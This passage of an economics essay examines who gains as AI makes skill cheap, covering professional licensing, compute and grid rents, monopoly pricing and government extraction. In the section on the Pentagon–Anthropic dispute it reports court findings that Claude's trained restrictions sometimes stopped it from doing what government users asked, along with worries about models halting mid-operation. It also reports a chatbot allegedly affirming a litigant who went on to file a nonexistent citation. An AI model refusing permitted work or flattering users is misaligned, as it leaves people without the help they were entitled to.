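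### Why the best-paid experts may not lose

If the Econlib argument is right, cheap expertise should shrink the profession's income and then its lobbying budget. Income has not fallen at the largest American law firms, whose revenue grew 13 percent in 2025 while their billable hours hardly changed.

Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that when AI improves cheaper law firms, the clients who care most about price leave the expensive ones first. In the simplest version of their model, a top firm's most profitable markup is one divided by the average price-sensitivity of its clients. Suppose each extra dollar an hour drives away 1 percent of the work from bargain-hunting clients and 0.2 percent of the work from loyal ones. If each group supplies half the firm's hours, the average is 0.6 percent and the best markup is about $167 an hour. If the bargain-hunters' share falls to a fifth of the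 hours, the average falls to 0.36 percent and the best markup rises to about $278.

The three authors work for micro1, an AI company that publishes some of the legal benchmarks they cite, but the court and revenue figures don't depend on those benchmarks. They note that work was moving between law firms well before generative AI, so AI can't be the only cause of the shift in 2025. Still, if lawyers do run out of money for lobbying, the richest firms won't be the first to run out.

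### More people reading the contracts

Favours are easier to hide when nobody has time to read the records. The Philippine public works department publishes its bids and contract awards, and *Recurrent losers* (2026) uses them to look for cover bids, which firms submit to lose so that a fixed tender looks competitive. Software can compare every loser in every tender, which no journalist could do by hand. *Explainable Detection of Anomalous Unit Prices in Public Procurement* (2026) presents a method that flags items for which a public body seems to have paid an abnormal price. Governments are trying such tools too. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) cites Alice, a Brazilian tool that the federal comptroller offered to states and cities in 2024 to help them spot suspicious tenders.

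These tools depend on the government publishing its records. Someone with the power to cancel the contract still has to investigate what they flag, because an unusually high price for gravel might mean a bribe or a long drive from the pit.

### The human signature

The Econlib essay raises the main objection to its own argument. It predicts that before AI can drain their income, tax advisers will cite privacy and liability and ask the government to invalidate AI-prepared returns unless a certified human has reviewed and stamped them. The essay expects a difficult political battle that either side could win. Rules that Americans adopted or fought over in 2025 and 2026 are a first test of this prediction.

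Limits on AI therapy can protect both patients and the providers who compete with it. Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Its stated purpose is to protect people from unqualified providers, and a troubled person is badly placed to judge a chatbot's advice. The state's licensing department, IDFPR, was also open about the protectionist reason. Its announcement, *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), promised to protect patients "while also protecting the jobs" of the state's providers. The version republished by Medical Design Development credits the state branch of the social workers' association with helping to produce the act.

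Nevada passed a similar law in 2025, and *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as the next to act. These laws differ in how much work they reserve for therapists. Tennessee bans AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, which prevents deception without reserving all the work for therapists. Utah lets therapy chatbots operate if they disclose that they are AI and keep users' data private, according to Quartz (2026). Rules like these would be enough if deception were the only worry. Illinois goes further, and the best defence of its law is that bad advice is still unsafe when it comes from a chatbot honestly labelled as AI.

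Rules on who may do legal work are much older than AI. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) traces two motives for them, protecting clients and protecting lawyers from competition. In 1841 the Illinois Supreme Court refused a brief signed by an unlicensed agent and said the licensing law protected clients from "pretenders". By the late 1800s, lawyers faced competition from corporations that did legal work without them, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services.

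In the case Kalish describes, a woman who had settled a disability claim allegedly fired her lawyers when ChatGPT agreed that she had been "gaslit". She then allegedly used it to write more than 60 filings, one of which cited something that didn't exist. The insurer, Nippon Life, is suing OpenAI for, among other things, practising law without a licence. There is a consumer-protection argument for the suit, since she gave up real lawyers for a chatbot, but insurers would also benefit if fewer people could sue them cheaply.

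Lawyers who use AI face a milder rule. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) include a rule on verifying AI-assisted work. Verification protects clients from invented cases and also keeps a paid lawyer in the process.

The safety argument is strongest in medicine. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure drug and was in effect practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. But rules that reserve medical advice for doctors also keep its price high. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, the economist David Autor describes medicine and law as services "monopolized by guilds of highly educated experts", and hopes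 that AI will let less specialised workers take on more of the work.

The backlash is real, but many proposals fail, and professions don't get every rule they might want. A New York bill would let people sue when a chatbot poses as a doctor, lawyer or other licensed professional. Its sponsor argues in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots* (Gonzalez, 2026) that software should face the same standard as a human impostor. The law firm Perkins Coie's analysis, *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors*, describes a broader aim of reserving professional advice for licensed humans, which would also protect their business. The bill had not passed when it went to the Senate's rules committee in June 2026. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) counted more than 250 state bills on AI in health care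 by August 2025, of which only a small fraction had become law.

### A signature or an hour

A rule that requires a human's approval doesn't always preserve the human's income. Suppose a county requires a licensed engineer to sign every drainage plan. If AI drafts the plan and the engineer needs two hours to check it instead of forty to write it, each engineer can sign twenty times as many plans. Competition between engineers should then push down the price of a signature, unless somebody limits the number of engineers or the number of plans each may sign.

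The Illinois act contains a signature rule and a stricter rule that does much more to keep therapists scarce. Under the signature rule, AI may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it, so one therapist could approve many plans. The stricter rule bars AI from communicating with clients in a therapeutic way, so an hour of therapeutic conversation still takes an hour of a therapist's time.

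### Knowledge and permission

Whether AI wears a rent away depends mostly on the source of the rent. If the rent comes from knowledge, such as how to interpret a permit manual, AI can copy that knowledge and competition can then erode the rent. But a rent that comes from a legal right others don't have will remain even if AI can copy everything the holder knows. Autor's example of nurse practitioners shows the difference. They are nurses with an extra degree who may diagnose patients and prescribe drugs, and their number in the United States nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022. To do work once reserved for doctors, they needed both training and permission. AI could replace some of the training, but only a change in the rules can provide the permission.

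Tax advisers and lawyers are somewhere in between. By law, only they may do certain work for other people, but people may generally do their own tax returns and bring their own lawsuits. Few people used to rely on that exception, but AI makes it far more useful. The Nippon Life case, still pending in October 2026, therefore matters well beyond one insurance claim. If courts treat a chatbot as a tool, customers can use it to avoid paying for the profession's exclusive right, but they could lose that option if courts treat it as an unlicensed adviser.

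The gravel firm has no such way out. It can write its own application, but it can't grant itself the permit.

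## Third view: returns go to the owners of compute, energy and land

Neither gravel firm owns the chips its AI analysts run on, the building that houses those chips or the grid that powers them. On the third view, most of the gains from cheap skill go to the owners of these inputs. As people use AI more, demand for chips, electricity and sites rises, and their owners can charge more even without political connections.

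### Ricardo's fields

In 1817 the English economist David Ricardo explained why some farmland earns rent. Suppose the same labour and tools yield 100 sacks of wheat a year on the best field, 90 on a middling one and 80 on a poor one. While there is enough of the best land for everyone, nobody pays to use it. Once a growing population has to plough the middling field, farmers will pay up to 10 sacks a year for the best one. Once they have to plough the poor field too, the best field rents for 20 sacks and the middling one for 10. The landowners' rent rises through no effort of their own, because demand has pushed farming onto worse land, but it can't exceed their field's advantage over the worst field in use.

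For a data centre, the poor field is often a site with no grid connection, where the developer has to generate its own power. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) puts the wait for a grid connection in Ohio at four to five years, against 12 to 18 months to get a gas turbine running on site. A 100-megawatt data centre running around the clock uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. If generating its own power costs $20 more per megawatt-hour than grid power (an invented figure), a site that already has a connection saves the data centre about $17.5 million a year and lets it open sooner. The site's owner can charge for that advantage, but if the owner asked for much more, the tenant would buy a turbine instead.

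Unlike land, more chips can be made, but owners of existing chips still earn economic rents during a shortage. In a June 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though much better chips had come out since. Smarter models had made an hour on the old chip more valuable.

According to a July 2026 commentary in Fortune, the five largest technology companies' capital spending exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and was expected to rise another 75 percent in 2026, to more than $700 billion. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the same commentary gives a forecast of about 950 by 2030, with demand from AI-focused sites tripling. The capital spending is already income for the companies that sell chips and turbines, but the technology companies may not earn it back.

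### Why a few firms may own the best models

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, give several reasons why a few firms may end up controlling the market for leading AI models. One is that training a model has a high fixed cost, while answering one more customer's question costs very little. The computing needed to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost an estimated $130 million, and spending on such training had roughly tripled every year.

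Suppose a leading model costs $1 billion a year to develop, and customers pay the whole industry $10 billion a year more than its running costs. That surplus can support ten competing models. If development costs triple each year while the surplus doubles, then after three years a model costs $27 billion a year, the surplus is $80 billion, and there is room for only two. If the surplus also triples each year, there is still room for ten. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether development costs or the surplus will grow faster.

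Data can also favour the leader, because users' conversations help train the next model. Korinek and Vipra don't consider this the main source of improvement, though, and cite work by Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can catch up if extra data soon stops helping. They also describe an "intelligence feedback loop", in which the company with the best internal model uses it to build the next one faster. Anthropic's use of Claude to write most of its code is an early form of this.

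Another worry is vertical integration, where one company owns several stages of production. Google designs its own chips, trains its own models and puts them into Gmail. A company in that position can favour its own products or choose who gets a new model first. OpenAI, for example, gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4. If one gravel firm got a better AI analyst six months before its rival, it would still have an advantage in skill for those six months.

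*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, predicted concentration among the leading models and competition behind them. GPT-4 was then well ahead of its rivals. But by November 2024, 16 companies had models that outperformed the original GPT-4. The top two models were so close that users would prefer the better one only about 55 percent of the time, and many observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Nvidia, by one estimate, had 98 percent of the market for data-centre graphics chips. If model makers all depend on the same supplier, competition between them may not pass the savings on to customers.

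In *From human capital to asset ownership*, Tholen (2026) similarly distinguishes AI applications, which compete, from the cloud platforms, models and hardware beneath them, which are concentrated and hard to leave. Tholen reports Maher and Aquanno's objection that true rent should appear as returns persistently above the average, and that even the leading technology firms don't earn such returns. Tholen replies that the paper's argument is about how owners earn their income and doesn't depend on unusually high profits. But the size of those profits matters a great deal to the question of who gains from cheap skill.

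### What a monopolist could charge

Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a much worse case, in which a single foreign company supplies all the AI. It charges each firm an access fee, $\phi$, and a usage fee, $p$, for each unit the firm produces. Firms use the AI only if

$$p \le m\left(\frac{F}{F+\phi}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)} - c$$

Here $m$ is the cost of making one unit without AI, $c$ is the cost of the skilled labour still needed with AI, and $F$ is a fixed cost that every firm pays. The number $\sigma$ measures how readily customers switch between firms.

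Suppose a tonne of gravel costs $10 to produce without AI, of which $4 pays for skilled labour and $6 for less skilled labour that AI can replace. With no access fee, the AI supplier can charge a usage fee of up to $6 a tonne, which is the entire saving. If a regulator caps the usage fee at $4 a tonne, and $F$ is $100,000 and $\sigma$ is 3, the supplier can add an access fee of about $56,000 and keep its customers. Athey and Scott Morton therefore warn that capping one fee shifts the rent to the other.

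The "double harm" falls on the displaced workers, who crowd into other jobs, where their pay falls. A moderate increase in the AI usage fee doesn't bring back their old jobs, because in this model each firm either adopts AI completely or not at all. The increase does raise prices and reduce the number of firms, which can hurt the workers a second time. Their low pay also limits what the AI supplier can charge. If the less skilled labour in a tonne of gravel now costs $5 instead of $6, firms will rehire people unless the usage fee falls to $5.

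The result depends on the supplier being a monopoly and on its profits leaving the country, so it fits a country that imports its AI better than it fits the United States. It also varies with the jobs displaced workers can find. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) is more hopeful about a competitive economy, finding that a fall in labour's share of income is more likely to raise wages than lower them. Owners can therefore take a larger share while workers also become richer, provided competition makes firms pass on their savings.

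### Imas and Trammell on what stays scarce

In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas, of Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, argues that the owners of machines might not get most of the income even if machines make nearly everything. As machine-made goods get cheaper, Imas expects people to spend more on the "relational sector", such as care, teaching and hospitality, where a human being is part of what the customer wants. In one of Imas's experiments, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print, but only 21 percent to that of an AI-made one.

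Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, had reached a different conclusion a few weeks earlier in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Trammell begins with the best case for human labour, writing a person's satisfaction as

$$u = 10(1 - e^{-K}) + (1 - e^{-L})$$

where $K$ is the amount of machine-made goods and $L$ the amount of human services. Machine goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. Yet someone who already has 5 units of machine goods gains just 0.07 from doubling them, while going from one unit of human services to two adds 0.23. As machine goods multiply, nearly all spending eventually goes to people.

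Trammell objects that the 10 doesn't stay fixed. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have used the same reasoning to predict that people would one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they wanted and spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones, and the share spent on singers stayed close to zero.

Imas and Trammell debated this in the comments under Imas's essay. Imas replied that singers are a poor measure, because nurses, teachers and therapists also sell human contact and make up a large part of the economy, and that rich people today still favour human services even though they can buy almost anything a machine makes. Trammell answered that they can't yet buy what AI will invent. Imas accepts that labour's share may fall but expects it to remain substantial, whereas Trammell thinks it will probably fall towards zero. They disagree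 about how quickly new machine-made goods will appear and how much people will pay to keep a human involved. Imas told Patel in the June interview that economists don't have the data to settle this.

Trammell's argument implies that owners of capital gain as a group, but the owner of any one scarce thing may lose out, because high prices encourage people to invent substitutes. Farmers learned to grow more food on less land, and Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth as new drinks appeared. A well-placed data-centre site could also lose its value, much as crushed rubble made the riverbank less valuable in the first view's high-elasticity example.

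### If AI replaces labour altogether

Ownership would matter even more if AI could do nearly all human work. Today, money often fails to buy talent because talent is scarce and hard for investors to recognise, and some of the best people care more about a mission than about pay. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and Blue Origin had much more money for most of its history, but SpaceX has achieved far more. If AI could do the engineering, anyone who could pay for the chips could run copies of an AI engineer. Results would depend mainly on how many copies a firm could afford to run, and clever newcomers would find it much harder to beat rich incumbents.

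Most people would also lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed at work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect full automation to make inequality grow without limit, and the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors to pass their lead on to their descendants. But governments could tax those fortunes or give citizens a share of them, so the owners would have a strong reason to seek political influence.

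### Sold or allotted?

Governments also influence access to several of the scarce things that AI needs. Councils issue building permits, legislatures grant tax breaks, regulators set the terms of grid connections, and some chips need an export licence. A data-centre owner's profit might therefore be partly rent in Ricardo's sense and partly the result of a political favour.

One way to separate them is to ask whether the first owner bought the scarce thing at a market price or received it from an official. In an open sale, the seller gets most of the rent, and friends in government are of little use to the buyer. If an official allots something for less than it is worth, the recipient keeps the difference, and a friend in office may help. The test has to be applied to the first owner because later buyers may pay full price. For example, when a riverbank with a gravel permit sells at market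 price, that price includes the permit's value, so the rent goes to the person who obtained the permit.

Firms mostly buy chips and gas turbines on the market, while governments allot building permits and special tax breaks. Grid connections are harder to classify, as a case in Ohio shows. By the summer of 2025 the utility AEP Ohio had stopped taking new data centres. According to E&E News' *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 50 customers had asked for 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand. Some had no firm plans to build, and an AEP Ohio manager called them "tire kickers".

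In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission ordered new terms for data centres, adopting a settlement between AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, the state's consumer advocate and others (PUCO 2025). Customers in the Central Ohio queue then had 45 days to request a formal study and pay for it (AEP Ohio 2025). AEP Ohio's parent company told the regional grid operator that the fee was non-refundable (AEP 2025). Customers who went ahead had to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserved, for up to 12 years, so a developer that reserved 100 megawatts and used 40 would pay for 85, according to Energy Central's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*.

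By February 2026 the 30 gigawatts of requests had shrunk to 5.6 gigawatts of signed contracts, as New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association contends that the first figure was inflated, according to Evans's *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. Either way, the old queue was a poor guide to who needed power. Krueger describes a similar problem with import licences, which were allocated in proportion to what firms requested and also attracted too many applicants.

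The connections weren't sold at a market price, since AEP Ohio held no auction and the commission approved the terms. But every large newcomer faces the same published terms, so officials weren't choosing favourites case by case, and a well-connected developer has little to ask for once the rules are in place. Influence would have mattered more while the parties were negotiating those rules. For now, AEP Ohio exempts data centres that already had service or a contract, along with new ones under 25 megawatts. There are ordinary reasons not to rewrite existing contracts, and the exemption for older customers may end, but until then those customers have a scarce connection without the new obligations.

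Some developers avoid the wait for grid power by generating their own. In April 2026 President Trump announced a 10-gigawatt data centre that will run entirely on new natural gas plants, with backing from the Japanese firm SB Energy, according to WYSU (2026). Gas plants also need permits, but a project the President has announced will probably get them quickly.

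## Fourth view: governments take the rents

The owner of a grid connection or a gravel pit can lose the rent from it, because a government can tax the owner, change the rules or demand a share. On the fourth view of where AI's returns will go, officials have more bargaining power than firms. Firms may compete for political access, but officials set the terms and can demand more once a firm depends on it.

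Some of this taking is harmless or even useful, as when the county auctions its gravel permit and spends the proceeds on schools. The worry is about officials who use their discretion to make demands of one firm that they don't make of its rivals, or who keep the proceeds for themselves.

### The grabbing hand

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who also worked on the talent model with Kevin Murphy, gave this view its name in their book *The Grabbing Hand* (1998). They assumed that politicians pursue their own aims, such as votes, money and jobs for supporters, and use their control over firms to achieve them. Many economists had instead pictured government as a helping hand that corrects market failures, while others wanted it to leave the invisible hand alone. Stigler thought that industries acquire regulation for their own benefit, but in Shleifer and Vishny's account officials may create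 a rule mainly because firms will pay to get round it.

Their earlier paper *Corruption* (1993) explains why it matters how many officials a firm has to satisfy. Suppose 100 firms want to dig gravel, and one gives up for every $1,000 that officials charge in bribes. A single official who controls the whole permit does best by charging $50,000. Fifty firms pay, and the official collects $2.5 million. Now suppose each firm needs two permits, from two officials who don't coordinate. If their bribes are $b_1$ and $b_2$, in thousands of dollars, one official tries to maximise

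$$b_1(100 - b_1 - b_2)$$

and the other does the same for $b_2$. Each ends up charging about $33,000. Only 33 firms now dig, and the two officials together collect about $2.2 million, less than the single official did, because neither counts the bribe that the other loses when a firm gives up. If either official could issue the whole permit, firms would go to the cheaper one and bribes would fall towards zero.

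A data centre can face both situations. Before choosing a site, its developer can make several countries compete for the project. Afterwards the developer needs a building permit, a grid connection, water and perhaps a tax ruling, and any of the offices responsible can hold up the project.

### The obsolescing bargain

In 1971 the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how foreign investors in mines and oil fields lose bargaining power over time, which he called the "obsolescing bargain". The World Bank's *AI's Political Impact* applies the idea to data centres and chip factories. Before building, a firm can go elsewhere, so the host government offers good terms. Once the firm has spent its money, the government can raise the tax rate it promised, renegotiate access to land or power, require the firm to keep data in the country or, in the extreme, seize the site.

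Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion and will earn $150 million a year above its running costs for ten years, or $1.5 billion in all (ignoring interest). Before construction, the government can ask for at most $50 million a year, since the firm must get its $1 billion back. After construction, if closing the site and selling the equipment would recover only $300 million, the government can take up to $120 million a year before the firm does better by leaving. But a firm that foresees this won't build, and the government will get nothing. A government that can't bind itself to a promise therefore loses investment, which is why it benefits from courts, treaties and a good reputation.

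AI data centres are less exposed than copper mines in that much of their cost is in chips, which the owner may be able to ship abroad. A company can also run the same model from another country. If the owner could recover $700 million instead of $300 million, the most the government could take after construction would fall to $80 million a year, which is still more than the firm would have accepted at the start.

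According to *AI's Political Impact*, firms that fear sudden rule changes look for higher returns, make shorter commitments and pass on less know-how, although firms routinely invest in heavily regulated places where the rules are stable. A government can also limit its own options by promising voters a national data centre, because it then has to get the centre built at home, while a developer that meets opposition can build in another country.

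So far, governments have mostly competed to give data centres money rather than take it. If the obsolescing bargain applies, then once the cloud companies have built their data centres in India, a later Indian government will try to end their tax holiday before it expires in 2047.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The clearest recent contest between an AI company and a government was over a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that restricted how they could use it. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives this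 history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated AI. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The department has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations.

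On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated Anthropic as both too dangerous to buy from and too important to be allowed to refuse. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal designation followed on March 3, under two laws.

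Anthropic told the court that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. But in court, the Justice Department defended much narrower restrictions than Hegseth had announced. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

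The two laws led to opposite rulings within a month:

| | Section 3252, on military procurement | Section 4713, from a 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, or otherwise "subvert" | Sabotage, or otherwise "manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling in 2026 | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful, September 25, by 2 votes to 1 |

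Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic couldn't view, change or shut down a copy that the department was already running. The day after the designation, the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to a deal. Agencies also kept discussing how to use Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. Lin noted that the department could still choose a different supplier, but held that its actions against Anthropic went further than the law allowed.

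In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had ample support for seeing a risk. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. (Lin had attributed one such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, to the use of an ordinary commercial version.) Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. The majority considered Anthropic's motives irrelevant because the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic's lack of a kill switch didn't change the result, since the department would need new versions and Anthropic would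 train those too. The majority rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and not because of its opinions.

The department has a reasonable case. A commander needs to know that a tool will work, and Katsas worried about models shutting down in the middle of an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, made a similar point after the California ruling. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

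That argument is a better reason to buy from someone else than to call the company a security risk. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson said she thought Congress wrote the 2018 law against deceptive sabotage, not against a supplier that openly enforces its contract. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the law, as the majority reads it, a potentially coercive tool. CCIA is a trade association for technology companies, so it has an interest in limiting the government's power over suppliers.

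On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Krumins, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026).

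The case is stronger evidence for the fourth view on power than on rents. The Pentagon demanded a contract term, not money, and the sales Anthropic stood to lose would go to its competitors rather than the treasury. But Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers to choose from. If several companies sell nearly the same ability, an official can punish one of them and lose little, so abundant skill may strengthen officials against the firms that supply it. Switching still took effort, though. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements.

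### A share of Nvidia's sales and of Intel

In two other cases, the American government did take money or property. Nvidia needs export licences to sell its advanced chips to China. In August 2025 it and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold there. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had persuaded him to accept less. That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a better chip, the H200, in return for 25 percent.

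Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In January 2026 the administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, which would apply to chips made in Taiwan that pass through the country on their way to China. The revenue depends on Chinese demand, and the first arrangement brought in little because Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips.

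Suppose a chip sells for $10,000 and costs $4,000 to make. A 25 percent share of the revenue gives the government $2,500 and leaves Nvidia with $3,500, whereas Nvidia would earn nothing without a licence. The government could take up to 60 percent before Nvidia stopped profiting from the sale. In this example, the firm keeps most of the rent even though the official can stop the sale by refusing a licence.

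In August 2025 Intel, the American chipmaker, gave up a stake of almost 10 percent to the government. The government paid $8.9 billion, less than the market price, using money that federal programmes had already awarded to Intel. Two weeks earlier, Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. By the end of 2025 taxpayers had a large paper gain on the shares.

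### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument to a time when AI can do most human work. They argue that states build schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. If AI companies earned most of the income, a government could live on taxes from those companies and gain less from investing in its people. They call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to grow slowly and leave their people poor. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of it in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia.

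The evidence from oil states is mixed. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods and found that oil didn't generally make them more authoritarian. They argued that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for effects of oil.

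Even dictatorships with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths among young children fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people for long, since AI surveillance and cheap drones could make a revolt hopeless.

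Norway is the best-known exception. It invests its oil income through a public fund worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each citizen. But it had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, so its example is more useful to countries that already have both.

The main objection to the intelligence curse argument is that voters and courts still bind governments. People don't need to pay much tax to have political influence. Pensioners, for example, pay less than workers but vote in large numbers, and governments look after them. Citizens of a democracy could also write a claim on AI income into law while they still have economic power. Drago and Laine accept much of this, and think democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse. The remaining dispute is over whether democratic institutions would hold if most people's work were no longer needed.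 The Anthropic litigation doesn't settle this, since one court stopped the executive and another deferred to it.

The comparison with oil is also weak because oil lies under the territory of the state that taxes it, while AI companies can earn money in a country without paying much tax there. A country that imports its AI might therefore lose the taxes its workers used to pay and gain no AI rents to replace them.

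### Friends as insurance

The fourth view looks like a rival to the first, in which political access becomes the scarce input, but each can make the other stronger. An official who is free to punish one firm is also free to spare another. Suppose officials penalise one gravel firm in ten each year, at a cost of $4 million to each firm they choose. A friend in the county government who cuts a firm's risk to one in fifty saves it $320,000 a year on average, without ever winning it a permit. (When a firm's share price rises because it has gained a connection, investors may be valuing this protection as well as any favours.)

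The appeals ruling makes such insurance more valuable to every company that sells technology to the American government. It gives them a reason to spend money on politics, as Anthropic has done, but agreeing to officials' terms may protect them better. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal as Anthropic's relations with the department broke down. Accepting the department's terms could have been enough to win the work, so the deal doesn't show that OpenAI relied on personal ties.

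This kind of insurance may also discourage firms from pressing for fair treatment. If the well-connected gravel company feels safe, it has little reason to help pay for a lawsuit that would limit the county's discretion, and it might even prefer its rivals to stay afraid.

### Extraction or capture?

Firms pay politicians under both extraction and capture, so payments alone can't show which is happening. The law professor Fred McChesney pointed out in 1987 that a politician can threaten an industry with a harmful law and collect money for dropping it. No law changes, so anyone looking only at new laws would miss the transaction.

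A better test is to compare the firm's position with what it would have been if officials had left it alone. A deal is extraction if it leaves the firm worse off and a favour if it leaves the firm better off. But it is hard to decide what "left alone" means. If Nvidia should have been free to sell to China, a 25 percent charge is extraction. If national security justified a ban, Nvidia bought an exemption from it, and the public gave up some security in return for the money.

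The behaviour of other firms can help distinguish capture from extraction. Capture is more likely when an industry asks for a rule and newcomers then find it harder to enter, as with the Illinois therapy law that a social workers' association helped to produce. Extraction is more likely when officials impose the rule and firms respond by leaving or building less. Terms that get worse soon after firms have sunk their money fit the obsolescing bargain, while terms that improve whenever a firm hires a former official fit capture.

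Intel may pass through both stages. The government first obtained shares for money it had already largely promised, which looks like extraction. It now gains when Intel's shares rise, so it has a reason to favour Intel over other chipmakers in contracts, tariffs and licences. Its decisions on these over the next few years will be better evidence of capture than the original deal.

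## Does cheaper lobbying mean less waste and a fairer contest?

A firm that wants a permit, or wants officials to leave it alone, pays for applications, expert studies, lawyers' letters and meetings. AI can now draft most of the paperwork for a small fraction of the old price. In the standard model of such contests, this does not reduce the money firms waste on chasing favours. Whether it lets small firms afford to compete with large ones depends on who could lobby cheaply before AI arrived.

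### Tullock's contest

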